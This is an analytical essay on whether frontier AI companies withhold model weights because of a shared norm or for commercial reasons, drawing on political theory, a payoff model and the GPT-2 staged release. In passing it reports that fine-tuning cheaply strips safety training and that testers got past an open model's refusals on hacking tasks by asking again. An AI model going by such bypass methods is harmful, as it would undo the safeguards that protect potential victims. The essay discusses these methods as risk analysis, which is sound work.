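# Why frontier AI companies withhold model weights: shared norm or commercial interest

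## What the three companies release and what they keep

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's output, and once training ends they determine how the model behaves. They are often called the model's brains (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it, while everyone else needs the holder's permission.

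OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) build many of the most capable models and keep the weights of their strongest ones private. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of large and capable models for anyone to download. People disagree about why the three companies withhold theirs. Some think the companies share a standard of responsible conduct, under which no developer should release a potentially dangerous model that it cannot take back. Others think the companies keep weights closed to protect their business and started talking about responsibility later. Both may be true. A government that counts on these companies to keep withholding dangerous models is relying on their motive, so it would help to know what that motive is.

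### What changes when the weights are public

gpt-oss-120b is one of the few large models that OpenAI has published. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights), and training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The finished file takes up 60.8 gibibytes, less than some video games, and the model runs on one high-end chip. Both the commercial and the safety arguments for keeping weights secret start from the fact that a model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy.

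A developer with closed weights keeps them on servers it controls and sells or grants access through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, works this way. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists its API price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

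By contrast, OpenAI says users can run its open-weight gpt-oss models on their own machines or through a hosting company. The models are not available in ChatGPT or the API, and OpenAI says it does not receive the data users process on their own systems. Users get the weights for free but pay for the hardware, and OpenAI does not help them when their setup breaks.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data and much of the code private, and most do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. But the weights determine who controls a model after release.

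In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, ban the people responsible, repair safeguards that someone has found a way around, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The company permanently loses these options after an open-weight release, because copies sit on private computers that it cannot see.

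Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will at first decline them too. But AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo this training easily. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A licence also gives the developer little control. OpenAI attaches a usage policy to gpt-oss, but a company that receives no data from other people's copies has little chance of noticing when someone breaks it.

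Users who have a model's weights can keep sensitive data in-house, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it staying the same, since no supplier can change or retire it. Some safety research also requires the weights, and AISI says this includes some of the work by its team that studies the inner workings of models.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, which can change its behaviour at a fraction of the original cost. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so competitors can copy a model's abilities without having its weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the closed companies sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

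Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what models already available make possible. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its staff simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber misuse with the company's own training tools. An internal safety group concluded that even this version stayed below the level of danger OpenAI classes as "High". The staff also ran the biology tests on other developers' open models, and on most of the tests at least one of those models came close to the fine-tuned version. Someone seeking to misuse gpt-oss would therefore gain little from its release. OpenAI was testing its own product, with some outside feedback, so a sceptic might want the tests repeated elsewhere, but the form of the reasoning is sound. The same reasoning offers less reassurance about releasing a flagship model, which usually has no open equal when it comes out.

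### Practice in late 2026

The table shows what each company offered at the start of December 2026.

| Company | Strongest models (closed weights) | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025); gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025); Privacy Filter (2026); Whisper, for speech recognition |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 | Gemma 4, in four sizes (April 2026) |
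| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | None |

OpenAI's open models are much less capable than its closed ones. When gpt-oss-120b came out, it approached the accuracy of o4-mini, then one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. OpenAI has since released closed models up to GPT-6.2, but its only new open models are specialised tools. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that sort messages according to a policy the user writes, and LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists another that finds and removes personal details in text. OpenAI described none of the releases it listed between July and early November 2026 as open-weight. Its strongest general-purpose open model is still gpt-oss-120b, which is about sixteen months old.

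Google shares more of its recent technology, but only in small models. It released the Gemma 4 family on April 2, 2026, and the largest model has 31 billion parameters, about a quarter of the size of gpt-oss-120b (Willison, 2026, *Gemma 4*). The smallest run on phones. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* explains that the models share their underlying technology with Gemini 3, Google's closed line at the time. The permissive Apache 2.0 licence replaces a stricter one used for earlier versions. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models since the first launch.

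Anthropic has published no weights for any Claude model, whether small or long out of date.

The three companies therefore all withhold the weights of their best models, but they differ in how they handle their less capable ones. Nothing about the technology forces them to withhold weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and that Amazon published those of Ergo on December 1. Both are among the strongest models anyone can download.

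### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Most people who measure the gap take an open model, find an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two release dates. Their estimates vary because they use different tests to compare performance.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking ability. The institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. It began with 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI then tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps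 and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

The headline range slightly understates how far open models lag, because it describes the better of the two. On the simulated network, V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking at the time, so V4-Pro's lag there was at least seven months. AISI cautions that it did not try especially hard to draw out the open models' full ability, which may make them look slightly weaker than they are, and that its simulated networks have no active defenders. It also declines to predict whether open models will soon match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview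 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing weights, puts the lag lower, at two to five months, in its fall 2026 report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The estimate is based on a composite leaderboard called AI World, and an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. In one test of web-page design, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic flagship from earlier in 2026. On a set of software engineering tasks, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69%, against 70% for Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. The estimate is a poor description of the gap on a test of scientific work, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models scored below 10%.

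Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The most recent figures, from Raschka, show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3, because a month had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

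The true gap may be wider than these numbers for two reasons. First, developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The exact figures may be out of date, but the difference between them is a reason to be cautious about any leaderboard. Second, as Raschka points out, the gap is measured from the date a closed model is released to the public. The companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before that.

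Even so, a few months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag for most purposes. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when network defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. For a company that sells access, it is also time when customers can't download an equally good model for free. Publishing a flagship model's weights would end both the preparation time and the commercial advantage.

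OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all keep their best weights private, but their conduct alone doesn't reveal whether they are following a common rule, acting in their own interests, or both. Similarly, if every shop on a street closes on Sundays, the shopkeepers may be keeping a custom and would think badly of anyone who broke it, or each may have separately concluded that Sunday trade doesn't pay. A passer-by would need to know more about the shopkeepers to tell which.

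## How to tell a norm from self-interest

Scholars of politics and law have long studied problems like that of the Sunday shopkeepers. They mostly ask why states keep customs that nobody enforces, or why officials follow rules when they would gain by breaking them. Their ideas also apply to companies with little adjustment.

### Rules and calculations

The organisation theorists March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, describe two explanations of why people act as they do. Someone who follows a logic of consequences estimates what each option would lead to and picks the one with the best results. Someone who follows a logic of appropriateness asks what a person in that role ought to do, and does it without first calculating whether they will benefit.

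In a later paper, *The logic of appropriateness*, Olsen and March (2004) say that people follow such rules because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate". *Logika stosowności*, the paper's Polish translation, breaks each logic into steps. A calculating person asks what their options are, what they value, and what each option would do to the things they value. A rule-follower asks what kind of situation this is, who they are, and what someone like them does in such a situation. A judge who turns down a bribe has usually asked the rule-follower's questions and never considered the odds of getting caught. March and Olsen point out that rules of this kind lie behind blood feuds and ethnic cleansing as well as moral heroism, so "appropriate" here doesn't mean morally good.

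The directors of an AI company are acting from self-interest when they compare revenue forecasts with and without a public release of their model. They are following a norm if someone remarks that a responsible laboratory doesn't publish weights it can't take back, and the others nod and go on to the next item.

March and Olsen acknowledge that real decisions usually involve both logics. Among other possibilities, they suggest that the logic that gives the clearer answer tends to guide the decision. A company can forecast lost subscriptions to some extent, but nobody can predict with much confidence how many attacks a published model would make possible. If they are right, any calculation will tend to give more weight to money than to harm. A simple rule against publishing would then appeal most to people who take the harm seriously but can't quantify it.

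They also suggest that people often enter an arrangement for what they can get out of it, then come to follow its rules because doing so has become part of their identity. A company might begin by withholding weights to protect its sales, then hire researchers who see secrecy as part of the job, and end up with staff who would object to publishing even if it were profitable. So proving that the practice began for commercial reasons wouldn't settle why the company continues it today.

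Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects that the two logics overlap a great deal and that it is hard to tell whether they are theories, perspectives or ideal types (deliberately simplified cases). This is a fair objection to a general theory of politics, but it matters less here, because the distinction is useful as long as rule-followers and calculators would behave differently in at least some situations that outsiders can observe.

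### What makes a rule a social norm

A company can have a private rule that no other company shares or cares about, but a shared norm requires that the companies' expectations of one another matter. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Bicchieri defines norms entirely in terms of expectations and preferences.

*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of that book, gives the formal definition. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and that enough other people expect them to follow it, which is a normative expectation. For some people these two beliefs are enough, because they accept that the others have a right to expect it. Others will follow the rule only if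 they also think someone might punish or reward them.

Closed weights are a norm in this sense only if Google knows of a rule against publishing dangerous weights and believes that OpenAI and Anthropic follow it and think Google should too. Google's preference for withholding must also depend on those beliefs, so that it would no longer want to conform if it stopped holding them. A company that would keep withholding after every rival had published is acting on something else, perhaps a moral rule or just a good business reason.

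The definition doesn't require everyone to comply, and Bicchieri expects some opportunistic cheating whenever a norm conflicts with self-interest. A norm can exist even when nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they thought the others would. A norm of withholding weights could therefore still exist during a wave of open releases.

Similar behaviour alone doesn't establish that a norm exists. Bicchieri gives the example of brushing her teeth, which she would do whether or not she expected it of anyone else. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because when people obey one, an observer sees nothing happen. When companies withhold model weights, the observer likewise sees only that nothing was released, and can't tell whether a rule or something else explains this without finding out what people believe and expect.

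Efforts to avoid an obligation can also be evidence of a norm. *The Rules We Live By* retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer who looked only for sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, although that norm explained why they repaired their roofs at night.

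Bicchieri thinks people need social norms where their interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, and her payoffs can be applied to two imaginary AI developers. If both withhold their weights, each gets 3. If both publish, each gets 1. If only one publishes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A developer that cares only about its own payoff will publish regardless of what its rival does, since 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. Both therefore publish and get 1 each.

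A norm-following developer ranks the outcomes differently: mutual withholding first, then mutual publishing, then publishing alone, and withholding alone last. So it withholds if it expects its rival to withhold, and publishes if it doesn't. A pure altruist, who cares only about the other party, would withhold in either case. Bicchieri also describes a benevolent player, who cares about both parties and makes the same choices as the norm follower. The only difference is that the benevolent player would rather withhold alone than publish alone, while the norm follower may prefer the reverse. So even in a game with two players and four outcomes, a player's conduct doesn't always reveal its motive.

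### Coincidence of interest

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each developer would gain by publishing while the other held back, which may not be true. If publishing a flagship model loses money whatever the rival does, every company will withhold its weights out of self-interest, without needing a norm to stop it from publishing.

The legal scholars Goldsmith and Posner make this kind of argument about states in *A Theory of Customary International Law*. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that lawyers infer from what states regularly do out of a sense of legal duty. Goldsmith and Posner examined four traditional areas of it: neutrality, diplomatic immunity, prize (the capture of ships in wartime) and jurisdiction at sea. They concluded that most of the supposed rules reflect "pure coincidence of interest". For example, two navies may leave each other's fishing boats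 alone because they have better uses for their warships, in which case calling the pattern a custom does not help explain it.

They also explain the remaining rules without any general norm. Some arise when two states deal with each other repeatedly and each behaves well for fear of what the other will do next time. Others come from coercion, where a strong state threatens to punish weaker ones that disobey. Companies could face either situation. Two laboratories might each withhold their weights only because the other would retaliate, and a government or a large investor might put pressure on all the laboratories at once.

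In *The Promise of International Law*, a review of a later book by the same two scholars, Guzman (2006) argues that their pessimism about law doesn't follow from their theory. Law can still constrain rational states in important ways. For instance, a state may honour a treaty out of self-interest, because breaking it would ruin its reputation, but the treaty still changes what the state does.

A company can also respond to a norm for selfish reasons. Suppose it would like to publish its weights but withholds them because it expects its researchers to resign and its rivals to denounce it. It is responding to a norm, because it would have published if not for other people's expectations. Under the coincidence-of-interest explanation, those expectations make no difference.

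### Calculating for other people's sake

A company may withhold weights because it has estimated how much they would help attackers and doesn't want to cause that harm. People who argue about AI companies' motives tend to leave out this possibility and assume that a company follows either a norm of responsibility or its own interests. A company with this motive weighs the consequences of release, but out of concern for others. It isn't following a norm either, because it would publish the same model if its estimate of the harm fell far enough, whatever its rivals thought.

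March and Olsen allow for this case, since their calculating actor judges results by "personal or collective objectives" and so may consider results for anyone. But they also observe that scholars who favour the logic of consequences tend to see actors as egoists, which may be why "calculating" and "selfish" are so often treated as the same thing.

Following a rule can also serve self-interest. Companies routinely guard trade secrets, and an engineer who locks up the weights because the company locks up everything valuable is following a rule that exists for the company's benefit.

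| | For the company's own sake | For other people's sake |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | "Publishing would cost us more in sales than we'd gain." | "Publishing would do more harm than good." |
| Following a rule | "We never give away our core technology." | "A responsible developer doesn't publish what it can't recall." |

The differences matter to a government that wants weights to stay closed. Evidence that a model is dangerous should influence a company that bases its decision on expected harm, but it will have little effect on one that bases its decision on sales, unless the danger brings a fine or a lawsuit. A company that follows a social norm will watch what its rivals do.

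### A model of the decision

A small piece of arithmetic shows when conduct can reveal a motive. Suppose that a company has finished training a model and will publish the weights if

G − L − λH − N(x) > 0

G is what the company gains from release, such as goodwill among programmers or new customers for its other products. L is the revenue it loses because people can run the model without paying. H is the marginal harm of the release, in money terms. λ (lambda) is the weight the company puts on that harm. At zero it doesn't care, and at one it would give up a dollar to prevent a dollar's worth of harm to someone else. N(x) is the penalty for breaking a norm that a share x of its rivals follow, including criticism, resignations and the discomfort of people who think the rule is right. N grows with x, and according to Bicchieri's account it drops to little or nothing once the company believes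 too few rivals still conform.

The formula is much simpler than economists' models of when firms open their technology. It also departs from the logic of appropriateness, since a real rule-follower doesn't weigh the rule as one disadvantage among others. March and Olsen reject attempts to treat either logic as a special case of the other. But Bicchieri's definition makes a similar departure. *The Rules We Live By* presents it as a "rational reconstruction", which need not describe how people really deliberate as long as it yields testable predictions.

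The table applies the formula to three imaginary companies. The first cares only about money, so λ and N are both zero. The second also weighs harm, with λ at one, but ignores the norm. The third cares about money and the norm but not about harm as such. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars. A company publishes when its total is positive.

| Situation | G | L | H | N | Money only | Money and harm | Money and norm |
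|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship model, rivals all closed | 40 | 100 | 30 | 30 | −60 | −90 | −90 |
| Rival publishes an equally good model | 45 | 20 | 5 | 5 | +25 | +20 | +20 |
| New business makes release pay | 120 | 100 | 30 | 30 | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Release pays, model nearly harmless | 120 | 100 | 5 | 30 | +20 | +15 | −10 |
| Release pays, rivals abandon the norm, harm unchanged | 120 | 100 | 30 | 5 | +20 | −10 | +15 |

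With a flagship model and no open rival, all three companies withhold. The gain of 40 is less than the loss of 100, so even the company that cares only about money withholds, and concern about harm or the norm can only lower the total further. This holds for any non-negative λ and N, as long as the release does some harm on balance. (Some people think open models prevent more harm than they cause, which would make H negative.) When G is below L, an outsider learns nothing about motive from a company's decision to keep its weights closed.

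Then a rival publishes an equally good model. Many paying customers can now get something similar for free, so the company has less revenue to lose, and L falls to 20. G might fall, because a second free model attracts less attention, or rise, because the company wants to win back programmers who have started building on the rival's model. In the table, G rises slightly. Attackers already have the rival's model, so marginal harm drops to 5. Fewer companies keep the norm, so N also drops to 5.

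A company that publishes its model weights after a rival does may have withheld them to prevent harm, to follow a norm, or to protect its profits. If it was concerned about harm, it may publish because withholding would no longer prevent much of it. If it was following a norm, it may publish because the rival stopped following it. In Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm on condition that others do, and stop when others stop. A rival's release is therefore a poor test of a company's motive, because it changes nearly all the relevant conditions at once.

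A better experiment would change only the money. Suppose the company starts renting out computers, and a popular free model would bring in customers. G rises to 120, while harm and the norm stay the same. The company that cares only about money publishes, and the other two withhold. If a company withholds in these circumstances, an observer can infer that λH and N together are at least 20, the profit it turned down.

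The observer still can't say how much of that 20 comes from concern about harm and how much from the norm. To find out, the observer needs a case where one changes without the other. If the norm covers all weights, not just dangerous ones, and the model is nearly harmless, the company that weighs harm will publish while the norm follower will withhold. If rivals begin publishing models that lack the dangerous abilities, the norm may collapse while the marginal harm of this company's model stays at 30. The norm follower will then publish, and the company that weighs harm will withhold.

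Publishing weights is also evidence about a company's motives, but only if the model could do real damage. OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss suggested that the models would add little to existing risk, so even a company very worried about harm might have published them.

### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence could help distinguish a norm from self-interest: the reasons people give in private, what companies do when their incentives change, cases where companies showed restraint against their own interests, and what rivals expect of one another and how they respond to violations.

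Public statements are weak evidence of motive because people can decide by following a rule and then defend the decision by its consequences, or the reverse. March and Olsen say this happens where society expects officials to follow rules, or to be rational, and that is hard to do. They suspect it is easier to pass off a rule-based decision as calculation than the other way around. Almost any act serves some interest, but rules are shared, publicly known and fairly stable, so it is harder to find one that fits a decision made for other reasons. Critics can therefore check a company's conduct against an announced rule about which models it will never publish, but they can check little in a statement that it weighed the risks.

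Emails, minutes and testimony should reveal more, because the speaker isn't addressing customers or regulators. March and Olsen's questions are a rough guide to reading them. Talk of forecasts and market share suggests commercial interest, while talk of what "a laboratory like ours" does suggests a norm. This evidence can still mislead, because people flatter themselves in private, and an employee worried about misuse may make a commercial argument to the board because it is the one most likely to work.

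A change in incentives helps reveal a company's motives only if it makes publishing more or less profitable without altering the harm or what rivals do. A new source of income might qualify. A company that reverses its policy soon afterwards, with no new evidence about danger, looks commercially motivated, though it may have had other motives too. In the table, the two scrupulous companies hold out against a profit of 20 but would give in at 31, so a company that gives in to a large profit may still have turned down smaller ones.

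The most direct test is whether a company holds back even when doing so goes against its own interest. Antitrust lawyers use a version of this test. Rival firms that charge identical prices may have agreed to do so, or each may have followed the market on its own. American courts don't treat identical prices alone as proof of an agreement. They look for further signs, including "acts against self-interest", such as a firm's refusal to cut its price when a cut would have won customers. The refusal makes sense if the firm knows that the others will hold their prices too.

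By the same reasoning, withholding weights is informative when the company had reason to expect to profit from publishing them. Such restraint would be evidence against the explanation that the companies' interests simply coincide, but it wouldn't show that anyone was worried about harm. Companies might hold back to protect a market they share, just as firms in a price-fixing agreement forgo a quick profit because they all do better together.

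A determined sceptic can also explain away any sacrifice by finding a hidden benefit in it, such as goodwill with regulators ten years from now, and counting that benefit as part of L. If every possible act is selfish, calling one selfish doesn't distinguish it from any other. The fair way to apply the test is to estimate G and L before looking at what the company did, based on what it could reasonably have expected at the time, including long-term benefits it had in view.

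The remaining test is how companies react when a rival publishes its weights. If each company withholds weights only out of self-interest, it should not object to the rival's release as such, and might even be pleased to see the rival make an expensive mistake. If the companies share a norm, we would expect the others to criticize the rival, or the rival to lose some standing or cooperation. But a free model also takes customers from the other companies, so one that calls the release irresponsible may really be objecting to being undercut. Criticism is stronger evidence of a norm when the release doesn't hurt the critic's business.

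Excuses can also suggest that a norm exists. *The Rules We Live By* describes how people get around a norm by disputing what kind of situation they are in, as when someone argues that a gift was really a bribe and so creates no debt. Similarly, a developer that publishes its weights and makes a point of explaining that the model is too weak to be dangerous may be acknowledging a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models.

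A lack of sanctions is hard to interpret, because an effective norm may produce none for years if everyone conforms. It is stronger evidence against a norm when a company publishes something its rivals consider dangerous and none of them objects. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because Bicchieri allows that some social norms are not enforced at all.

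## The case for a shared norm

People who believe that a shared norm keeps frontier weights closed can point to a safety argument, made by both OpenAI and Anthropic, that would apply to any responsible developer, whatever its finances. They can also point to a public record, starting in 2018, of AI developers trying to work out together what they should publish.

### The safety argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest current version of this case in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and American officials were deciding how to respond, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei answered that the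 company had never sought one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He worries that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may raise this risk because developers can't withdraw them and find it very hard to add guardrails or monitor use. He also suspects that in biology, capable models will help attackers more than defenders. Serious critics dispute each of these premises.

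A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take back weights it has published. Even companies that publish their best models accept this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk, and three of its eight authors work for Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese company that released GLM-5.2. The asymmetry matters most when a model has a dangerous ability that its testers missed. The developer can write a fix but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), can't make everyone install it, and companies that build on the model inherit its flaws.

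The best reply concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds when other models are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, but that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have achieved little. This is a good reason for one company to publish, but only if other companies have already published similar models. If every developer able to build such a model withheld it, any single release would add far more risk. Someone worried about misuse would therefore want a shared norm rather than leave each company to assess its own marginal risk.

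Delaying release also has drawbacks. Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that developers and governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have solid evidence of harm. Otherwise, uncertainty alone could justify withholding almost anything new, and everyone else would have to rent essential tools from a few companies. He would accept outside testing before release and a documented decision about the risks. These steps would catch some dangerous models, but not those whose dangerous abilities the testers missed.

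Considerable evidence supports AISI's observation that people with the weights can often undo a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects the experiments. One team removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards, so a user may remove them without meaning to. Toh and Jain conclude that testing the published model is of little use in predicting how its modified versions will behave.

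Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models have the same weakness. Toh and Jain themselves cite researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. The developer of a closed model can at least detect such an attack and cut off the customer. Brooks argues more broadly that a model's refusals were never supposed to be society's main defence. Someone who wants to build a weapon still has to buy materials, and the companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can refuse to supply them. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run and modify, which limits the danger mostly to well-resourced attackers. These are reasons to think that society could survive losing the safeguards, but they don't show that the safeguards would last. Amodei allows that the technology might change this, and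 mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that could make open-weight models safer.

The objection about monitoring is partly a disagreement about values. A company that can see misuse on its servers can also see its customers' private data. Brooks notes that closed providers can only promise to respect privacy, while someone running a model on their own machine doesn't need that promise. Open weights also let outside researchers look for flaws that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Brooks concedes that access controls and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce several kinds of risk, and that the companies can shut out users such as the Chinese military. Tse and colleagues note that a closed provider sees little of what customers ultimately do with its model. Monitoring catches some attackers, but nobody in this debate seems to know what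 share.

The case for a shared norm depends heavily on whether capable models help attackers more than defenders. Amodei gives the example of a model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily available materials. He says a defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Supporters of open weights claimed in a July 2026 industry letter that capable models help defenders more. Its signatories included Nvidia, Palantir and OpenAI (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). They have a good case in computer security. Tse and colleagues describe how defenders can run open models on their own systems to find weaknesses and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed suppliers. The claim is much weaker for biology,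 because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

The evidence is limited on both sides. Toh and Jain report that the NTIA, an American government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should prepare to act if capabilities grew. In August 2025, Brooks wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim has been harder to defend for hacking since AISI measured large jumps in models' hacking ability in April 2026. Amodei claims only that attackers are at least as likely to benefit as defenders, and wants developers to settle the question by testing.

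He would make such tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks any extra risk from open weights should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He sounds more like someone who weighs the harm to others case by case than someone who follows a rule against publishing powerful weights. The argument also doesn't apply to the oldest Claude models, which Anthropic still withholds even though they are now much weaker than models anyone can download.

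### How developers built the standard

OpenAI made the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, freely available. In its Charter, a statement of principles from spring 2018, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Clark (2018), then in charge of policy at OpenAI, attached the Charter to testimony before a House of Representatives committee that April and described it as recently published. The Charter doesn't mention weights, and the sentence is a prediction about OpenAI with no demand on anyone else. But OpenAI had no product to protect from open competitors at the time, so the prediction is hard to dismiss as an excuse made up afterwards.

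In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write fairly convincing English. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company quoted its Charter as the reason for withholding the model and published a much smaller version instead. It called the decision "an experiment", admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and said that AI researchers would eventually need to deal with the question of "publication norms".

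Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions in what it called a staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI left time between versions to study their risks and benefits.

| 2019 | Largest version published | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could help people deceive others on a large scale |
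| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model's weights in November, once it judged that the added risk was small. It still saw potential for harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had already fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But people in a Cornell survey rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish.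 It also acknowledged that determined people could build such a model without its help.

Other developers' behaviour in those months is better evidence of a norm. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted similar staged releases for their own models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a small version of its text generator, explaining that it was the same size as the versions others had made public. DeepMind discussed the need for publication norms in connection with its own research. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Yet at the time of its August update, OpenAI knew of no public release of a model that size, although several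 groups could have made one.

AI21's explanation comes close to meeting Bicchieri's definition, because the company chose how much to publish based on what others had published. OpenAI concluded, "Coordination is difficult, but possible." It added that companies found it awkward to discuss unreleased systems with one another and often didn't know whom to call.

Clark was open about wanting to set a precedent. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would eventually need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some because none existed. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, praised the attempt but doubted that GPT-2 deserved so much fanfare. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment",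 the practice of introducing more capable systems step by step so that society can adapt.

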